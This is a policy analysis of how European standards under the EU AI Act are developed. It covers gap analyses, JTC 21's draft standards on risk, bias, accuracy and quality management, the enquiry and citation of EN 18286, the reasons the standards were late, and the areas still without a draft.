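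Galvagna reached this view by analysing the 2021 proposal and EU standardisation policy, holding a workshop with civil society groups, and interviewing experts in spring 2022. Five of the seven interviewees named in the report took part in JTC 21. Galvagna called the research "not conclusive" because most of the other members whose names were public declined to be interviewed and the committee had only just started work.

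That forecast has held up well so far for risk management. JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

However, one of Galvagna's own examples shows that political and technical decisions are harder to separate than the argument suggests. A committee consisting mainly of representatives from five large lift manufacturers once set a minimum colour contrast for lift buttons. The figure looked technical, but it was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission refused to cite the standard. Committees therefore do make value judgements, sometimes by setting a number, and official review can catch some of the bad ones.

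Galvagna thought that more participation by civil society would help committees notice such problems but probably would not settle the questions the law left open. The report therefore suggested that the Commission write common specifications after wide consultation, or that a new benchmarking institute set thresholds.

*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes a dilemma for the committee. It arguably lacks the legitimacy to decide the value questions itself, but if it seeks consensus among people with opposing interests, it may never get one. The paper also points out that European bodies have an advantage over ISO, because EU fundamental rights law gives them some guidance and they don't need worldwide agreement.

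### What standards in older sectors specify

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, compares AI standards with those in established fields such as medical devices and machinery.

| Step | Established sectors | AI standards in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a possible harm | Levels of severity, such as minor injury or death, combined with levels of likelihood in a grid | Instructions to document consequences, with no meaningful guidance on rating harm to rights |
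| Decide whether it is acceptable | A policy on acceptable risk, and in medicine official guidance on weighing risks against benefits | Instructions to set criteria, with no meaningful guidance on how |
| Choose safeguards | Four safety levels in IEC 61508, on functional safety, with a list of actions for each | Five levels of transparency in IEEE 7001, with no link to the level of risk |
| Test the product | EU specifications for tests for HIV and other conditions, which fix the number of experiments, the metrics and the pass marks | Mostly general requirements, vague on technical detail |

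Harms are hard to rate largely for legal reasons. A physical injury fits on a scale from temporary discomfort to death, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains 50 rights, and courts usually decide how serious an infringement is. It isn't obvious, for example, whether wrongly rejecting a job applicant is worse than revealing someone's medical history.

The problem with testing is largely scientific. Engineers can check ordinary software part by part and then check how the parts work together. They can't divide most machine learning models this way, so they have to rely on testing the models' behaviour. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

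The older sectors are slightly less settled than this comparison makes them look, because ISO 14971, the medical device standard, also lets manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable. But they can base that decision on clinical studies and long practice, while a company estimating the risk of discrimination usually has neither.

Regulators can sometimes make a sound judgement about an AI product without an AI standard. Pouget and Zuhdi report that 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the EU's CE marking between 2015 and March 2020 without AI-specific standards. Most did narrow tasks and learned from well-defined, closed datasets, so regulators understood them well enough to assess them.

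General-purpose AI removes much of that confidence. These models have no specific intended use, and they learn from datasets too large and varied to examine closely. Responsibility is also divided between companies, whereas functional safety standards usually assume that one developer controls the data, design and testing. For example, a company that builds a hospital triage tool on another firm's language model can test the tool but may know little about how the model was trained.

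Pouget and Zuhdi point to a partial solution in IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software. It requires manufacturers to assess any ready-made software they use, and to add controls and tests if the supplier's documentation is inadequate. AI standards could set similar rules and require model developers to disclose what companies building on their models need to know. This would improve the evidence about the triage tool, but it would not set a limit on how many patients the tool may wrongly send home.

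### Fixing the process but not the outcome

One reply to these criticisms is that a standard can specify the process, evidence and criteria for a decision without specifying the outcome, as the JRC expects standards to do for accuracy and human oversight.

Bisconti and Galisai would add a second layer, in which general standards define the tests and sector standards set the thresholds. For example, a general standard could explain how to measure the share of urgent cases that a system misses, and a clinical standard could set the maximum for triage. The plan is convincing for medicine, where specialists already have evidence and accepted ways of setting targets, but less so for recruitment, where employers, applicants and courts may disagree about what a good result is.

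In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. They identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most. They expect the European accuracy standard to support sound procedure but leave the main choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. They also doubt that standards for particular tasks, such as computer vision, will give explicit guidance on them.

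### Testing the reply on unequal error rates

Suppose a firm has three versions of a CV sorter. The table shows how many suitable applicants each version rejects, in tests large enough that chance has little effect on the results.

| Version | Rejected per 1,000 suitable women | Rejected per 1,000 suitable men | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 100 | 250 | 5 percentage points |
| B | 140 | 130 | 270 | 1 point |
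| C | 160 | 130 | 290 | 3 points |

A standard that specified only the process and the evidence would still help. It could require the firm to report errors separately for women and men, and to test enough people. With only 100 suitable women and 100 suitable men, the margin of error on version A's gap would be about 9 points either way, so the firm couldn't tell whether the gap was real.

The standard could also include a criterion that rules out version C, which is worse than A for both women and men. A simple limit on the gap could have the opposite effect, since a maximum of 3 points would allow C and forbid A.

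A firm must still choose between versions A and B. Version B treats women and men more equally and rejects fewer suitable women, but it rejects 20 more suitable people in total. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two firms could follow the standard and choose differently. An inspector could confirm that both had done what the standard requires, but would need a rule from discrimination law or another public source to find that one had chosen wrongly.

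The Commission could supply part of that rule. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that it might require further investigation if job evaluation scores consistently differed by 20% between groups, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical services. This kind of trigger is easier to agree on than a limit, because it doesn't declare any gap acceptable. But whether a system sets it off still depends on the metric. Version A accepts 85% of suitable women and 90% of suitable men, a relative difference of about 6%, which is well below a 20% trigger. If the trigger were based on wrongful rejections instead, Version A would exceed it, because it rejects 15% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men, a relative difference of 50%.

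JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, may leave even more for the firm to decide. According to ETUC, it addresses bias that the provider or the organisation using the system does not intend, in line with their own specifications. If the firm's specification allowed a gap of 5 points, the firm might argue that version A had no unintended bias. The draft's scope also refers to the framework of the AI Act, which should limit that argument, but the standard would still start from a specification that the firm wrote.

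### Evidence on fundamental rights from 2025 and 2026

Leaving the outcome to providers works only if they can recognise the rights at stake. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), suggests that many can't. It draws on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias.

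Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, though both are basic rights. Many interviewees relied on human oversight to reduce risks, but overseers can also be biased or trust the system too much. The sample is small, and FRA held the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, when many interviewees were still waiting for guidance on the Act. The findings are therefore better evidence of what providers need from a standard than of how they will behave once they have one.

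FRA wants the guidance accompanying the risk management standards to cover privacy, equality and access to effective remedies in every sector, and to give practical examples for each high-risk area. A standards committee can write much of this guidance. FRA also calls for public investment in research and bias testing, and for well-funded independent bodies to check companies' self-assessments, neither of which a standard can provide.

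The draft risk management standard of May 2026 meets part of this need. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes risks to the organisation itself, which avoids the main problem with ISO/IEC 42001. It has about four pages of requirements on setting criteria for acceptable risk. An annex of about five pages covers fundamental rights, including how to set these criteria when a system interferes with a right. However, the annex is only informative, so it leaves the weakest part of current practice to voluntary guidance. This may be a reasonable choice for a committee that doubts its authority to interpret rights.

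CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) announced a formal agreement under which FRA will bring its research and expertise to JTC 21. The agreement came in January, a month after the committee finished its draft on risk management for the Commission to review, so FRA's influence on that standard may depend on later revisions.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much influence the agency has. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president about the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Ombudsman considered this significant partly because harmonised standards could affect fundamental rights, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.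 Without those records, the public can't find out who argued for or against a particular value judgement in the finished standard.

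## From a reported gap to a new European standard

Some gaps need research or a political decision, but a committee can close others by writing requirements. JTC 21 has approved at least one project for each of the ten areas in the Commission's request, and many of these projects address weaknesses that the JRC and ENISA had reported. This doesn't prove that the reports led to the projects, because the Commission had ordered standards on the same subjects. JTC 21 would have had to write something on human oversight even if nobody had compared ISO's standards with the Act. A participant's statement that a finding led to a decision is stronger evidence of influence than the fact that a draft came after a report.

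### What JTC 21 decided in 2024

JTC 21 prefers to build on international standards because this limits divergence and speeds up delivery, according to the notes on a project dashboard it published in 2024. It writes its own standards where that is necessary or more efficient. ETUC, which reprinted the dashboard in September 2024, described much of this European work as "designed to fill gaps" between the Act and the documents available, or soon to be available, from ISO. So some kind of gap analysis shaped the work plan, but ETUC doesn't say who did it.

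By then JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness. A joint project would have produced a single text for Europe and the rest of the world, but countries with no equivalent of the AI Act would have had to agree to it. ETUC attributes the decision to "the specificities of the European context" but doesn't list them. They probably include the Act's definition of risk as harm and its focus on products, since the JRC's main objections to the international standards concerned these two points.

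JTC 21 also adopted two new projects, one on quality management for the Act and one on conformity assessment. It kept working with ISO and IEC on other subjects, including logging and language processing, with ISO in the lead.

The quality management project has the best-documented origin. Its editor, Adam Leon Smith, traces it in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* to May 2024, when the Commission's AI Office said that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act as adopted. He explains that ISO/IEC 42001 therefore stayed out of the harmonisation process, and JTC 21 began prEN 18286 to address the Act's requirements.

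The Commission webinar of May 2024, at which Soler Garrido criticised the standard, may have prompted this decision, though Smith doesn't name the occasion. The JRC's brief of October 2024 can't have prompted it, because it came out after JTC 21 had adopted the project.

The evidence on risk management is weaker. In 2024 the working group set up three teams to work on terminology, when a risk is acceptable, and how the standard would fit with existing risk frameworks. The first two subjects closely match the JRC's criticisms, but anyone comparing the Act with ISO's standards would have noticed the same problems.

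The dashboard shows that JTC 21 had considered a separate document on how to define accuracy thresholds but decided to cover them in the trustworthiness standard instead. A note beside the entry reads "Alignment on scope/depth with EC/JRC needed". The committee therefore planned to agree with the Commission and the JRC on what the standard should cover and in how much detail, though the note doesn't record what either of them wanted.

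Similar wording in a gap analysis and a later draft standard may not mean that one influenced the other. The draft on datasets covers representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and the JRC had asked for measures of nearly the same qualities. Both texts could have taken the list from Article 10 of the Act, which requires data to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors.

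### Which draft answers which gap

The table pairs the main gaps with JTC 21's drafts. It leaves out cybersecurity, for which the draft is prEN 18282, and conformity assessment, which has a project but no public draft.

| Reported gap | Draft | What the draft covers | Evidence that the gap led to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk standards protect the organisation and offer mostly guidance | prEN 18228 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Moderate: JTC 21 declined joint work because of the European context |
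| ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the Act's duties on quality management | prEN 18286, now EN 18286 | A quality management system for providers, aimed at compliance with the Act | Strong: the editor cites the AI Office's view of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| No minimum content for logs, and few rules on informing users or choosing oversight measures | prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Moderate: part of the trustworthiness work that JTC 21 kept European |
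| No general rules for choosing and testing measures of accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Moderate: JTC 21 planned to agree the depth with the Commission and the JRC |
| Existing work describes bias but sets few requirements | prEN 18283 | Assessing and treating bias in data, models and systems | Weak: the Commission's request is a sufficient explanation |
| Data standards don't tie quality to the system's risks | prEN 18284 | Creating and managing datasets, with measures of their quality | Weak: the request and Article 10 are sufficient explanations |

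The two trustworthiness drafts were originally a single draft. In June 2025 ETUC reported that the working group was considering a split because some subjects were further along than others, and by November JTC 21 had approved separate scopes. This let the group finish logging, transparency and oversight without waiting for robustness, where the research is less settled. According to a note on the 2024 dashboard, little more content on robustness was available, "since this is the frontier of research at the moment".

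Piercosma Bisconti, who called evaluation methods immature in a 2026 paper with Galisai, is listed on the dashboard as editor of the trustworthiness standard. When the same people analyse the gaps and write the drafts, ideas can move between the analyses and the drafts without being cited.

In January 2023, the JRC recommended that Europe use IEEE's draft P7003 for bias. The dashboard's column for related work in other committees is blank for the bias standard. The JTC 21 experts may still have read P7003, but the dashboard entry gives no evidence that they built on it.

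### The Commission's checks as a continuing gap analysis

A published gap analysis covers one version of a text, while the Commission repeats its comparison with the Act as the drafts develop. In February 2025 JTC 21 sent it provisional drafts of six standards:

- the trustworthiness framework, before the split
- risk management
- cybersecurity
- datasets
- quality management
- bias.

By April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of the first five, according to ETUC, and the working groups were using the comments to revise their texts.

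The checks then became more frequent. A presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes AI Office staff as actively participating in the working groups and continuously assessing whether the drafts meet the request. ETUC reported that in November 2025 the Commission confirmed it would formally assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. Previously, a draft could go through an enquiry and receive a thousand comments before it was found unsuitable for citation.

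The Commission did such a check on the working draft of the cybersecurity standard in autumn 2025 and listed improvements the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. ETUC says the drafting team responded with a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The draft reached its enquiry in May 2026, though the working group had once hoped for July 2025. The review can't explain the whole delay, because the Commission asked for changes after that date had already passed.

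Unlike outside analysts, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard. The committee may ignore a gap found by the JRC or a university, but if the officials who decide on citation find the same gap, the committee has to close it or accept that the standard will give no presumption of conformity on that point.

The disadvantage is secrecy, because JTC 21's drafts are confidential except during the enquiry and the Commission hasn't published its assessments of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Commission missed a gap or a working group talked the Commission out of a reasonable objection. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wanted a more open and inclusive process, made the complaint that led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into these standards. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)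 on 27 November. Publishing the assessments beside the finished standards would let outside analysts check both.

The Commission's reviews can also miss gaps between drafts. Suppose a recruiter overrides a CV sorter's decision. The oversight clauses might leave the recording of overrides to the logging clauses, which might leave the choice of events to the risk management standard. If that standard requires only "suitable" records, each text would look complete on its own, but none would require the sorter to record the override. JTC 21 has a technical coherence forum to catch such problems. It looks for inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps across the working groups, partly by following specific examples from one draft to another.

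### How prEN 18286 failed its enquiry and then passed

In October 2025 prEN 18286 became the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. ETUC reported that the working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, but the draft failed the enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026.

A draft standard passes a CEN and CENELEC vote only if enough national members vote in favour and those members represent enough of the population. A draft that most countries support can therefore still fail if several large ones do not support it. According to ETUC, prEN 18286 met neither requirement, so the lack of support went beyond a few large countries.

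The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments on a draft of about 55 pages. ETUC doesn't report what the comments were about or why members voted against the draft, so the vote is evidence of disagreement but not of a gap. Some members may have thought that the draft left parts of Article 17 uncovered, and others that it demanded too much of small companies.

A draft agreed in a working group can still meet objections at the enquiry. The experts who wrote it have spent months negotiating its compromises, but a national committee may be seeing the full text for the first time, and may consult companies, unions and authorities that took no part in the drafting.

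The project editor proposed an answer to every comment. Experts who disagreed with an answer could ask the group to reconsider it, and the group set aside 2 to 6 March in London for these requests. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

The failed enquiry also cost the draft a shortcut. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC had allowed JTC 21's standards to skip the formal vote, the last ballot of national members, but only after a positive enquiry. prEN 18286 therefore needed a second ballot. It first went through a further review of its suitability as a harmonised standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains. The rest went quickly:

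- **11 June 2026:** the formal vote closed, according to CEN, and this time the draft passed.
- **12 July:** CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286.
- **14 October:** the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records.

The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The citation came exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement.

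The scope of the October 2025 draft included the "improvement" of a quality management system, but the final standard's scope lists only its definition, implementation and maintenance. It also adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. Both changes bring the standard closer to the Act and further from a general management standard, though CEN doesn't explain them. Anyone who mapped the draft to Article 17 should check the mapping against the published text.

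EN 18286 was probably easier to finish first because it did not depend on other standards. The October draft had no normative references, which are documents that a user must also follow to conform. It referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more information on fundamental rights, but that reference was not binding. A binding reference would have tied the timetable of EN 18286 to that of prEN 18228, which was still a working draft.

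Publicity about the standard can make it seem to close more gaps than it does. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A provider's quality management system needs procedures for all four, but the standard supports Article 17, which requires the provider to have such a system. The standard can require the maker of a CV sorter to have a procedure for testing human oversight, but this would not give the firm a presumption that the oversight itself meets Article 14.

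The word "harmonised" can also mislead. On 30 July CEN-CENELEC correctly called EN 18286 the first harmonised European standard for the Act, but the presumption of conformity began only with the citation 11 weeks later.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission and the standards bodies have explained the delays differently. In November 2025 the Commission's representatives blamed them largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In their presentation to the Council two months earlier, the standards bodies stressed that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many experts were new to drafting standards.

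These explanations are compatible. JTC 21 had enough members, with about 200 people registered for its meeting in Copenhagen that November, but too few who both understood the technology and could turn it into requirements that an assessor can check. Those who could do both had a heavy workload. The risk management group alone had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider its answers to comments, and in March 2025 JTC 21 had issued a paper with tips on managing stress.

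The drafts on bias and datasets fell furthest behind schedule. In June 2025, JTC 21 planned to ballot both that August, but by November it expected to have only working drafts in December. A working draft on bias went out in March 2026, and the committee aimed to send both texts to the Commission by 15 June, before any public enquiry.

The technical board took three steps to speed up the work in autumn 2025. These included providing an option to skip the formal vote and asking JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some experts objected to these measures, and the chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. A small group can agree on wording much faster than a large one, but it is also more likely to overlook a problem that only a trade union or a hospital would notice.

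The third step was a pause on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. It lasts until the public enquiries on the requested standards are over and the working groups have dealt with the comments. The pause saves the time of scarce experts, but work on gaps outside the ten areas has to wait. If a national body had proposed a European standard on testing whether AI models can help people make weapons, JTC 21 could not have registered the project.

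Working quickly also meant postponing some work within the ten areas. The risk management group set aside its early work on a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard, and planned to resume the catalogue in 2026. Such a catalogue could help the many providers who, as FRA found, don't recognise which fundamental rights their systems affect.

The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. They signed the amendment on 8 July 2026, before CEN and CENELEC had adopted any of the requested standards, and published it on 24 July, nine days before most of the duties were due to begin.

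The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. That could have rewarded companies for slow drafting, since many have experts on the committee. The final law uses fixed dates. If a standard is late again, providers will have to meet the duty without it.

### Which standards are ready in December 2026

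EN 18286 is the only requested standard that CEN and CENELEC have published and the Commission has cited. The table shows the latest stage that the standards bodies and ETUC have reported for each of the others. JTC 21 does much of its work in private, so some of these drafts have probably reached a later stage than the table shows.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
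| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until July 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission for review in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in March 2026, due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
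| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment framework | Checks of AI systems | Draft expected in December 2025 |

None of these gives a provider the presumption of conformity yet.

None of the European AI standards published so far gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so counting them makes progress look much greater than it is. By May 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI. Eight came from ISO and IEC, including the risk management guidance ISO/IEC 23894. JTC 21 wrote the other three, which are technical reports and contain no requirements. Several more international standards have followed, including ISO/IEC 42001.

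The history of EN 18286 gives a rough timetable for prEN 18228. After the enquiry on EN 18286 closed, CEN and CENELEC took just under six months to adopt it, and the Commission took another three to cite it. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt prEN 18228 in mid-January 2027, about six weeks before the Commission's request lapses, and the Commission would cite it in late April. Providers would then have about seven months to apply the standard before the duties begin on 2 December 2027.

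There is less time for the bias and dataset standards. If a working group agreed on a text in January 2027 and the remaining steps took a year, as they did for EN 18286, the citation would come in January 2028, a month after the duties begin for recruitment, education and credit scoring. A positive enquiry would save time by removing the formal vote. A single precedent is a poor basis for a forecast, but the margin is small enough that a provider should plan for the possibility that no standard on bias will be cited in time.

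The conformity assessment standard may be further behind than either. In June 2025 JTC 21 expected a ballot on the draft by September. By December it had relaunched the editorial team and was aiming for an enquiry by February 2026, but ETUC's newsletter for that month covered the other main drafts and not this one. Without this standard, assessors will have to adapt general procedures to AI, and the gap in their competence that ENISA reported in 2023 will remain.

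### Gaps without a draft

The largest gap with no European standard in preparation concerns general-purpose models, including the severe risks that Ziosi and Barrett and their colleagues studied, such as help with biological weapons. JTC 21 is not drafting a standard for these models because its projects respond to the Commission's request, which covers only high-risk systems. The Code of Practice fills part of the gap.

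AI products that are also covered by older safety laws, such as medical devices, need further standards, which the July amendment obliges the Commission to request. The existing drafts apply across sectors, so a device maker can use them, but it will have to work out for itself how the drafts' risk criteria fit with those it already applies under medical device law.

Standards for AI agents are at an even earlier stage. In autumn 2025 SC 42 was planning to amend its two basic standards on AI concepts and machine learning to add terms for agentic AI. Shared terms are a necessary start, but even this step may be slow. SC 42's previous amendments to the same two standards, which covered generative AI, were still going through ballots in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared.
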